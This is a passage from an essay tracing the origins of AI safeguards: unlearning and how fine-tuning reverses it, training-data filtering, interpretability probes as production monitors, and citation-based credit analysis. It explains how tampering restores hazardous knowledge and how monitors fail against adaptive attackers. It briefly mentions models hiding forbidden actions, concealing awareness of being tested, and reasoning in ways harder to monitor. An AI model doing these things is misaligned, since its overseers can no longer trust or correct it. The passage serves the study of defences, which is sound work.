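The first term applies to texts to forget, $x_f$, such as biology papers, and pushes the model's activations towards the novice's by a distance set by $c$. The second applies to ordinary texts to retain, $x_r$, and keeps the activations where they were. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Circuit breakers use the same two-part design.

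The team tested the method on two open models. Guessing at random would score 25% on all three tests.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse than CUT on Zephyr-7B. After the one that worked best on biology, the model still scored 45.2% in that subject, and its MMLU score fell by nearly five points. This supports the claim that the new purpose needed a new method. CUT was still imprecise, since the models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

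Lost knowledge may not explain all of the fall in the biology score. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that scores 29% is no longer using even that shortcut, so it may have stopped functioning on the subject as well as forgotten facts. Li's team saw something similar when they attacked Yi-34B with an automated jailbreak. The original model gave the answers in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Li's team took this as a sign of robustness, but they had tried only one question from each subject.

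### Knowledge that comes back

For an attacker who can fine-tune a model, fine-tuning is a better option than a clever prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for making language models resist such tampering and concluded that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo them. In the paper's own tests, even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly weakened the protection from circuit breakers. The owner of an unlearned model could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

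One explanation, which O'Brien's team quotes from earlier research by Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If so, the model still has the knowledge after unlearning, and a little more training removes the wrapper.

These results reversed an argument in the WMDP paper. Li and colleagues had considered filtering the training data but pointed out that users could put the knowledge back through fine-tuning. They preferred unlearning partly because a company could apply it after any fine-tuning, just before serving the model. That works only while the company controls the model, so it offers little protection for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change.

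### Filtering the training data

O'Brien's team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove biology that might help with weapons. The first filter passed any document that contained fewer than two words from a blocklist. In one version, a small classifier then checked the other documents, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

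The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology papers, more than ten times as much as the models protected after training. But they could still use a passage containing the answer if it was supplied with the question. Circuit breakers helped with this, so the two defences work well together. No combination, however, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models.

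Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) published a similar experiment the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They chose filtering because unlearning had proved hard to do cleanly, and they adapted a constitutional classifier to find documents about weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so they describe this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even without filtering, the models had little knowledge of the subject, so the experiment provides less evidence than O'Brien's about what filtering could do for a more capable model.

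Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for frontier developers, though even the largest model was tiny by their standards.

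Filtering predates these teams' work. Rathi and Radford trace it to research from 2019 onwards on toxic text, including work by Colin Raffel, Samuel Gehman and their colleagues. Other researchers filtered web text to improve its quality or to train models more efficiently. These earlier researchers had already found the main difficulties. Filters for offensive language made mistakes that reflected cultural bias, and unwanted words often appeared in otherwise useful documents, so deleting whole documents wasted good data. The second problem is one reason Rathi and Radford give for filtering smaller pieces of text.

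In toxicity research, models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford expected the same problem with medicine, but their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did.

### What developers use

OpenAI has filtered weapons knowledge from the training data of at least some models. When it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it reported that it had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful text from their pretraining data, especially on hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. GPT-4o was a frontier model in 2024, so OpenAI was filtering for this purpose about a year before *Deep Ignorance* appeared.

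OpenAI's documents for its newer models are vaguer. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes text "filtered for quality and safety" and lists keyword rules and classifiers for illegal material. It mentions neither unlearning nor a filter for weapons knowledge, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI used neither, since developers disclose little about their data. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

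Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists refusal training and classifiers as the company's current safeguards and says they don't change what the model knows. It also explains why a company might want to keep that knowledge in the model. Virologists and security engineers need it, and a developer that filtered it out of the training data would have to train a second model for them. With classifiers, Anthropic can sell one model as both Fable and Mythos. Li and colleagues had proposed the same division in 2024, with an unlearned model for the public and the original for approved users.

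Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a possible way to avoid this cost. Their method, GRAM, adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology neurons can change, so deleting them later removes most of what it learned about virology. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deletion was about as effective as filtering and about as resistant to fine-tuning, while unlearning after training was easy to reverse. Like Bourtoule's shards, GRAM confines the influence of some data to a part that the developer can replace or delete, though this doesn't prove that GRAM drew on the earlier work. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

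The most detailed public account of filtering in a released model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot found that the extra training was also making the model better at hacking, which it had not set out to teach. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related material from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, but kept general programming tasks.

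Moonshot then measured how often the model could write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released model on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had managed 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Hacking probably depends more on general programming skill than weapons biology does on general science, which would make hacking harder to filter out.

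Filtering is therefore in use, but none of these three companies reports using unlearning on a deployed frontier model.

### Credit for a technique that few developers use

Unlearning for safety meets the test for a new technique better than filtering does. The new goal changed what counted as success, and the earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried fell short of the new standard. Privacy researchers deserve credit for the original idea, and the WMDP team, drawn from both communities, deserves credit for turning it into a way to remove abilities. But a technique that companies don't deploy hasn't protected anyone who uses Claude or GPT, so unlearning should get little or no credit for current safeguards, however many papers cite it.

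The WMDP paper has been more useful as a test than as a method. O'Brien's team and Anthropic both used its questions to measure the effects of filtering, and O'Brien's team also built its blocklist from the WMDP collection of biology papers. The WMDP team therefore shares the credit for research on filtering, even though it had argued against filtering.

The new purpose changed which topics were filtered far more than it changed the filtering method. Language-processing researchers have the best claim to the method, and the companies to its deployment. *Deep Ignorance* added evidence that filtering can withstand prolonged tampering. Its authors included Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed AI safety via debate, and Stephen Casper. Their evidence came too late to explain OpenAI's first filters. OpenAI hasn't published how it developed those filters, so nobody outside the company can tell whether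 the idea came from alignment researchers, biosecurity specialists or the engineers who were already cleaning the data.

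## Independent rediscovery: interpretability

Interpretability has a fuller public record than data filtering because its researchers have published most of their work in papers or on blogs. They still disagree about who deserves credit for it.

Independent rediscovery happens when a group works out a method without knowing that somebody else already had. A group that borrows without credit knew the earlier work, or got the idea from someone who did, and failed to cite it. The paper lacks a citation in both cases, so readers can only tell them apart with evidence of what the later group had read, whom it had talked to or how it arrived at the method.

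Earlier researchers deserve part of the credit for whatever a group builds with a method it borrowed from them, including a safeguard. If the group rediscovered the method instead, it only has to acknowledge that they were first, since it would have built the same thing if they had never published.

### Two histories

The older of the two groups in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history came from language processing. From 2016 its members studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to find out how much linguistic structure the networks had learned. Interest grew when the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, arrived in 2017. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting such models, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. In 2020 ACL gave the subject its own track at the main conference.

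The newer group began with images. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published a series of articles on "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that perform a recognisable function in a vision model. Most machine-learning researchers paid little attention to language at the time. Saphra found that papers at ICML 2020 were over three times as likely to cite the main computer-vision conference as any ACL conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe call Olah's approach "crucial and novel" in vision, where most interpretability researchers were highlighting important pixels.

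Several of the circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, and a year later they described induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier words to the current one. Given the sequence "ABABA", an induction head finds an earlier "A" and, together with a second head, predicts that "B" comes next. Language-processing researchers had already described individual heads with predictable behaviour, but Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining how two heads interact went further.

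The two groups had little contact, which made rediscovery likely. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether. They joined because they thought language models might threaten humanity and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some of them opposed formal publication in case it sped up dangerous capabilities. Many language-processing researchers did not know this community was growing, and the newcomers' popular reading guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

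### Linear probes

A linear probe scores a model's activations with a weighted sum. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one word, the probe calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that, for example, the text is harmful. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and $b = -1$, the sum in the exponent is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. A real probe may read thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

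Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, seven years before Bengio turned to AI risk. Language-processing researchers began using probes the same year to see what linguistic information a network's activations contained. In 2018 and 2019, several language-processing teams, including one with Sam Bowman, reported cases where probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network's representations. A probe can learn a task by itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes.

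Mechanistic interpretability researchers later adopted probes for their own questions, such as whether a model represents a statement as true. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". His complaint may have been fair to the papers he had in mind, but papers on production monitors from both Google and Anthropic cite Alain and Bengio, so for this safeguard the later group borrowed the method and gave credit.

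### Activation patching

A probe shows that information is present in a model, and activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the activations from the first run, copies some of them into the second and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, and patching raises the second to 0.5, the copied activations account for half the difference.

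Saphra and Wiegreffe credit separate teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger with first applying patching to neural networks, in 2020. Neel Nanda, who wrote a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, instead attributed the technique to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which used it to find and edit facts in a language model. In his guide, Nanda counted patching, but not Meng's paper, as mechanistic interpretability.

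Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-wrote both the Vig paper and the Meng paper, so Meng's team can't have rediscovered the method independently. Nanda credited the wrong academic paper rather than claiming the method for his own community, and readers who learned the field from his guide probably repeated the mistake. In this case the earlier researchers lost recognition even though nobody took their idea.

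### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change the model's output. The idea that directions in a network have meanings goes back at least to word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave numbers close to those for "queen".

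In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues searched for vectors that would make an unmodified language model produce a chosen sentence. In 2023 Alex Turner and other alignment researchers found a simpler method. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. The CUT unlearning method finds its direction by the same kind of subtraction.

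Subramani's team was first to steer a language model with such a vector. Turner's team had tried the subtraction on a network that guides a mouse through a maze before turning to language models, and it found the vector in a different way. Of the four methods, this one looks most like independent rediscovery. The novelty was in the procedure, since both teams could draw on ten years of work with word2vec.

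### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a much longer list of features $\mathbf{f}$, nearly all of them zero, and then uses the list to produce a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In a common version, training minimises

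$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises long descriptions. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and every active feature has a value of 1, a description with 20 active features and an error of 0.3 has a loss of 0.5, while one with 60 active features and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 0.7. Training therefore favours the shorter description, and researchers hope that each of its features stands for one concept.

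The mathematics comes from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in the 1990s to explain how the brain processes images. Language-processing researchers were working on sparse representations by 2018. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and others applied sparse coding to the activations of a transformer language model, an approach very close to that of the later work.

Alignment researchers took up the problem in 2022. Anthropic published a study of polysemanticity in small artificial networks, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed sparse autoencoders as a remedy in a post on the Alignment Forum. In 2023 two teams, one led by Hoagy Cunningham with Sharkey as a co-author and the other led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, reported that the features they found in language models were easier to understand than neurons. Bricken's team was open about applying a known method, and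 put "dictionary learning", an established name for this family of methods, in its paper's title. The new contribution was evidence that the method gave readable features in language models.

### The complaint and the reply

The academics' objections peaked in 2023, mostly on social media. Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations, but said it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Others wrote that particular results were not new, or that the newcomers ignored ACL publications. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who share much of this frustration, list close parallels between the old and new research. These posts and parallels are good evidence that the newcomers hadn't read enough, but not that they copied, because people can't take ideas directly from papers they haven't read.

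Newcomers to interpretability repeated old arguments because they didn't know the earlier work. Critics of sparse autoencoders have asked for experiments that change a feature and measure the effect on the model, because finding a readable feature doesn't show that the model relies on it. Language-processing researchers asked for the same kind of evidence in probing studies several years earlier.

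According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), the mechanistic community replied that its detailed explanations of how a network works gave deeper insight than the older research. This is true of induction heads but harder to defend for probes. A stronger argument for the newcomers is that they aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks to make AI safe, which was more ambitious than most earlier work, and that their members at Anthropic could study the company's own models, which outside academics could not. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which it was selling at the time.

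Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with interpretability's new popularity and much of its recent growth, along with the millions of dollars in grants that followed. They also note that many language-processing researchers now call their own work "mechanistic". This doesn't excuse missing citations, but it is relevant to who turned interpretability into a safeguard, because doing so required engineering.

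The split has narrowed since then. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a joint agenda whose authors include Nanda and researchers from Anthropic and the alignment organisation Apollo Research, as well as professors at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, and Atticus Geiger, whose team was one of the first to use activation patching.

### Probes in production

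Of the four methods, only probes have a well-documented role in protecting live products. They are attractive because they reuse the model's own activations and so need very little extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes did about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. In a 2025 test, Anthropic found that linear probes matched a separate jailbreak classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

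Google has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A basic probe averages its scores over every token, so a short harmful passage in a long document hardly changes the result. If ten tokens out of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.001. Training on long prompts would have helped but cost more than ten times as much. The team instead designed probes that score a prompt by its worst part. One version calculates a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten tokens and uses the highest.

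The best probes built by Kramár and colleagues were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy was highest when the system used the probe's score in clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers say the findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but that their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

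Anthropic's engineers worried more about false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over a sliding window during training, so that one odd word doesn't get a whole conversation flagged. Their probe also picked up signals that a separate classifier missed, so the final system uses it both for the first screening and alongside that classifier. The 0.05% flag rate came from a shadow deployment, in which the system ran on real traffic before the company relied on it to block anything. The lead author, Hoagy Cunningham, had worked on sparse autoencoders, but when he needed a detector for a product, he and his colleagues used the method from 2016.

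By October 2026, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, could call probes "a standard tool" for monitoring language models in real time. They trained probes on 20 open models and measured the error as the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example below a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For one family of models and the task of telling true statements from false ones, the lowest error followed

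$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model therefore cuts the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, needed about 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the largest, with 72 billion, needed about 240.

These results suggest that probes became more useful as models grew, which is encouraging for companies with very large models. But the researchers built their test sets from public data, and nobody in the experiment tried to fool the probe. The earlier studies they cite on detecting harmful requests include the paper by Zou and Hendrycks that Belinkov had criticised. Production monitoring therefore draws on the academic tradition both directly, through Alain and Bengio, and indirectly, through newcomers who had neglected parts of it.

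Academic machine learning supplied the idea of probes and the working method. The people who adapted probes to frontier models worked largely in the safety teams of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Nanda is a co-author of the Gemini paper. These teams belong to the alignment community if membership depends on employer or motive.

### From explaining networks to watching them

The methods most closely associated with the mechanistic community have been less useful as safeguards. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Patching and steering remain mainly research tools for investigating why a model did something.

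Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that companies currently monitor models largely by reading what they write, including their reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic's investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real system or tried to hide a forbidden action.

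Probes are seriously limited for this purpose because they detect only what their labels define. The natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1 can reveal things researchers didn't think to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. A sparse autoencoder also compresses and reconstructs activations, but a natural language autoencoder compresses them into ordinary text.

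That training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main line of defence. Anthropic therefore has the best claim to having developed this kind of monitor, but for now such monitors only supplement older safeguards.

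### The return to single neurons

Language-processing researchers were linking single neurons to sentiment, grammar and bias by 2019. The mechanistic community also began with neurons, but most of its members switched to studying learned features because of polysemanticity. In 2026 some of them changed their minds. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the original circuits articles and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain part of the difference,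 but Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on what researchers count as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper in the first and the Gospel writer in the second. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

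*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* then tested neurons as safety tools. Neurons steered models about as well as trained steering vectors did. They also helped to show that most of the unlearning methods tested hid hazardous knowledge without removing it. Without any labelled examples, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

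## What citations show

Much of the argument over interpretability was about missing citations. Citations are a natural place to start on any question of credit because they are public, dated, and usually chosen by the people who did the work. A citation can show that the later researchers knew of the earlier work by the time they published and thought it worth mentioning, but not whether they read it before or after doing their own work, whether they needed it, or what they would have done without it.

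### Ways to trace a lineage

Backward tracing starts from a finished technique. The historian lists the works its paper cites, then the works those cite, and stops at a chosen date. This suits the question of where a safeguard came from, but the list grows quickly. If every paper cites 30 others, three steps back can give 27,000 references.

Forward tracing starts from an early work, such as Akrour's 2012 paper on learning from comparisons, and collects everything that later cited it. This is a good way to find out how far an idea spread, but a poor way to find where a safeguard originated, because the historian has to choose the early work before starting.

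Main-path analysis looks for the most important route through a network of citations. For each citation, a program counts how many of the routes from the oldest papers to the newest pass through it, then follows the citations with the highest counts. For example, the 2017 RLHF paper by Christiano and colleagues cites three early papers on learning from human feedback, by Knox, Akrour and Wilson. The Constitutional AI paper cites the 2017 paper directly, and also cites OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, which cites the 2017 paper. Ignoring any citations among the three early papers, there are six routes from them to Constitutional AI. All six pass through the 2017 paper, but only two start from each early paper. A single main path would therefore keep the 2017 paper and drop at least two of the early ones. This means the method favours papers that bring together scattered earlier work.

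Historians can also sort citations by function. They read the sentence around each one and note whether the authors took a method from the cited work, took data from it, compared their results with it or used it to explain why the problem matters. This is slow and depends on judgement, but it shows which papers supplied an algorithm and which gave a reason to want one.

### What reference lists leave out

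Researchers stop citing an idea once everyone in their field knows it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". The 2017 paper cited Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for the formula behind its reward model, and Arpad Elo's book for the chess ratings that the formula resembles. Five years later, Bai and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model for Constitutional AI and reported their results as Elo scores, but didn't cite Bradley and Terry, Elo, Akrour or Wilson. None of their dated references is older than 2017, and 15 of the 26 are from 2022, so someone who read only that list might think preference learning began in 2017.

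Authors also make ceremonial citations, which acknowledge a well-known work without drawing on it. Bai and colleagues cite a paper on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and shogi program, as an example of AI that performs some tasks at or beyond human level, though many other papers would have served. A simple count gives this citation the same weight as the one to the 2017 RLHF paper.

Famous authors tend to get credit for work that less famous people did first, a pattern Merton called the Matthew effect. This may help explain why DeepMind's gridworlds paper credited the problem of side effects to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* instead of to Stuart Armstrong, even though *Concrete Problems* cited his earlier discussion of it.

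Databases of academic papers generally leave out forum posts, so they undercount the alignment community's work the most. For example, Sharkey's proposal to use sparse autoencoders was a post on the Alignment Forum, and *Concrete Problems* drew on Christiano's blog. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, excluding non-public research. The prominent clusters it lists include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias, and the largest producers include Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. Someone who used such a database to assign credit would find academic researchers nearly everywhere, partly because they publish in the venues it covers.

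Unpublished company work leaves no citations. Someone may deserve credit for inventing OpenAI's filters for GPT-4o, for example, but no paper names that person.

Other parts of a paper can fill some of these gaps. In their contribution statement, Bai and colleagues say their ideas developed in conversations with many of Anthropic's staff, and name 11 of them, including Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and Chris Olah. They also thank the staff and workers of Surge AI, Amazon MTurk and Upwork, who get no credit in a citation count, for most of their research data.

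### Two studies with different time windows

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out whether its research spending had paid off. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists traced what was new in 20 weapons and other military systems, such as the Polaris missile, back to its sources. The teams relied more on old files and people's memories than on citations. They found 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

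The result pleased the department, which had directly or indirectly supported 95% of the knowledge that went into the weapons, although it had paid for only about $10 billion of the $16 billion the country spent on the relevant research. Only two of the 710 events came from undirected research, which scientists do to understand something rather than to solve an assigned problem.

But the teams had counted only work done since the Second World War. By the project's own figures, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. A weapon designed around 1960 could hardly contain any undirected research from after 1945. The final report acknowledged that the project had not examined the role of basic science, and warned against using its findings to judge the value of all earlier knowledge.

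The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a reply called TRACES in 1968. TRACES traced the origins of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, with no fixed starting date. It followed magnetic ferrites, a material used in computer memory, back to crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the events it recorded were undirected research.

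The figures from TRACES allow an estimate of how much the time window mattered. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events aimed at a particular application. A 20-year limit would therefore have removed most of the undirected work and cut its share of the total from 70% to about half. That is still far more than the two events in 710 that Hindsight found, so the window can't explain the whole difference.

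Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the projects in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) and found other differences. Hindsight examined upgrades to existing weapons, while TRACES chose new inventions, which probably owe more to recent science. TRACES also let each team classify events without detailed rules. Pirtle and Moore add that Hindsight found fewer events near the start of the period it covered, so a longer period might not have added many.

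Both projects also favoured the kind of research their sponsors paid for. Lane (2023), in *H*, a chapter of an alphabetical guide to innovation policy, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight before the debate was settled. The same suspicion applies to anyone who traces AI safeguards while seeking funding for one of the two communities.

### Sorting the references of Constitutional AI

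The reference list of the Constitutional AI paper is short enough to sort by hand. It mostly gives only names, titles and dates, which is enough for two of the possible membership tests.

The social-network test can count a cited work as the alignment community's if it shares an author with *Concrete Problems*, and as academic otherwise. By this rule, 11 of the 26 references belong to the alignment community and 15 to academic machine learning. InstructGPT is one of the 11 because Christiano co-wrote it, but a program matching printed names would have missed it, since the list prints only the paper's first ten authors and he isn't among them.

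The content test can be applied to titles, counting a work as alignment if its title is about getting an AI system to behave as people want, or about supervising or checking it. The alignment community now has 18 references and academic machine learning has 8. Eight papers have been reclassified as alignment, including the one on DeepMind's Sparrow, and an Anthropic paper about whether language models know what they know has been reclassified as academic machine learning.

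Both tests make obvious mistakes. The network test classifies OpenAI's paper on self-critiquing models as academic, although Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher, co-wrote it. The content test credits the alignment community with Facebook's work on stopping chatbots from being offensive, which had nothing to do with losing control of AI. Another reader might also classify two or three of the titles differently.

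Sorting the same references by their main function gives a more useful result.

| Main use in the Constitutional AI paper | References | Alignment by shared author | Alignment by title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Prompts and test questions | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Comparison with related work | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Motive or future plans | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 11 | 18 |

The method references are the 2017 RLHF paper, OpenAI's work on summaries, Anthropic's earlier paper on an RLHF assistant, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", and three papers on getting models to reason in steps. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" supported using a model's probabilities as training labels. Bai's team took the instruction "Let's think step-by-step" from one of the reasoning papers, by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues.

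The references cited for motivation or future plans are the proposals for amplification and debate, an Anthropic experiment on supervising models, the AlphaZero paper, and Perez's work on automated red-teaming. Removing them would not change the training procedure.

Most of the difference between 11 and 18 comes from related work that Bai and colleagues compared with their own. The method references split nearly evenly between the two communities under either test. Bai and colleagues also called the methods of three papers "very similar" to their first phase. If those papers count as method references too, the split is still fairly even, with the alignment community having 4 of 10 by shared author and 6 of 10 by title. The citations therefore support the conclusion that both communities supplied substantial parts of Constitutional AI's method, but not a percentage for each.

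Five of the references are earlier Anthropic papers, and all five pass the network test. Without them, the alignment community's share falls from 11 of 26 to 6 of 21 when counted by shared author, but hardly changes when counted by title, from 18 of 26 to 14 of 21. Researchers have good reasons to cite themselves when they reuse their own data and code, but self-citation by a company that publishes often can make its community look more influential.

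### The 2016 agenda as an ancestor of RLHF

A genealogy of AI safety posted on LessWrong in July 2026 has the opposite problem, because it starts from a list of events instead of references. It records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, and describes a clear lineage for RLHF from *Concrete Problems* in 2016 to the preferences paper in 2017.

Christiano and colleagues, however, credited their method to Akrour, Wilson, and Bradley and Terry. *Concrete Problems* is one of their 45 references. They cite it for the concern that a system's objectives may not match people's values, and for the odd behaviour that results when an agent maximises a reward that captures only part of the goal, as happened in Pong. They don't cite it as a source for their algorithm.

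The genealogy correctly connects the two papers, since Christiano and Amodei worked on both. This connection helps explain why the experiment happened at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, but not where the method came from.

The genealogy's data do not include the method's earlier sources. The five events it lists from 2005 to 2012 are all foundings of organisations, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind, so TAMER in 2009 and Akrour's papers of 2011 and 2012 are missing. As with Hindsight, the choice of what to collect largely determined the answer. A history of RLHF begins with the alignment community if it starts in 2016, with academic machine learning if it starts in 2009, and with Ernst Zermelo's formula for comparisons if it starts in the 1920s.

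### When a technique stops being called safety

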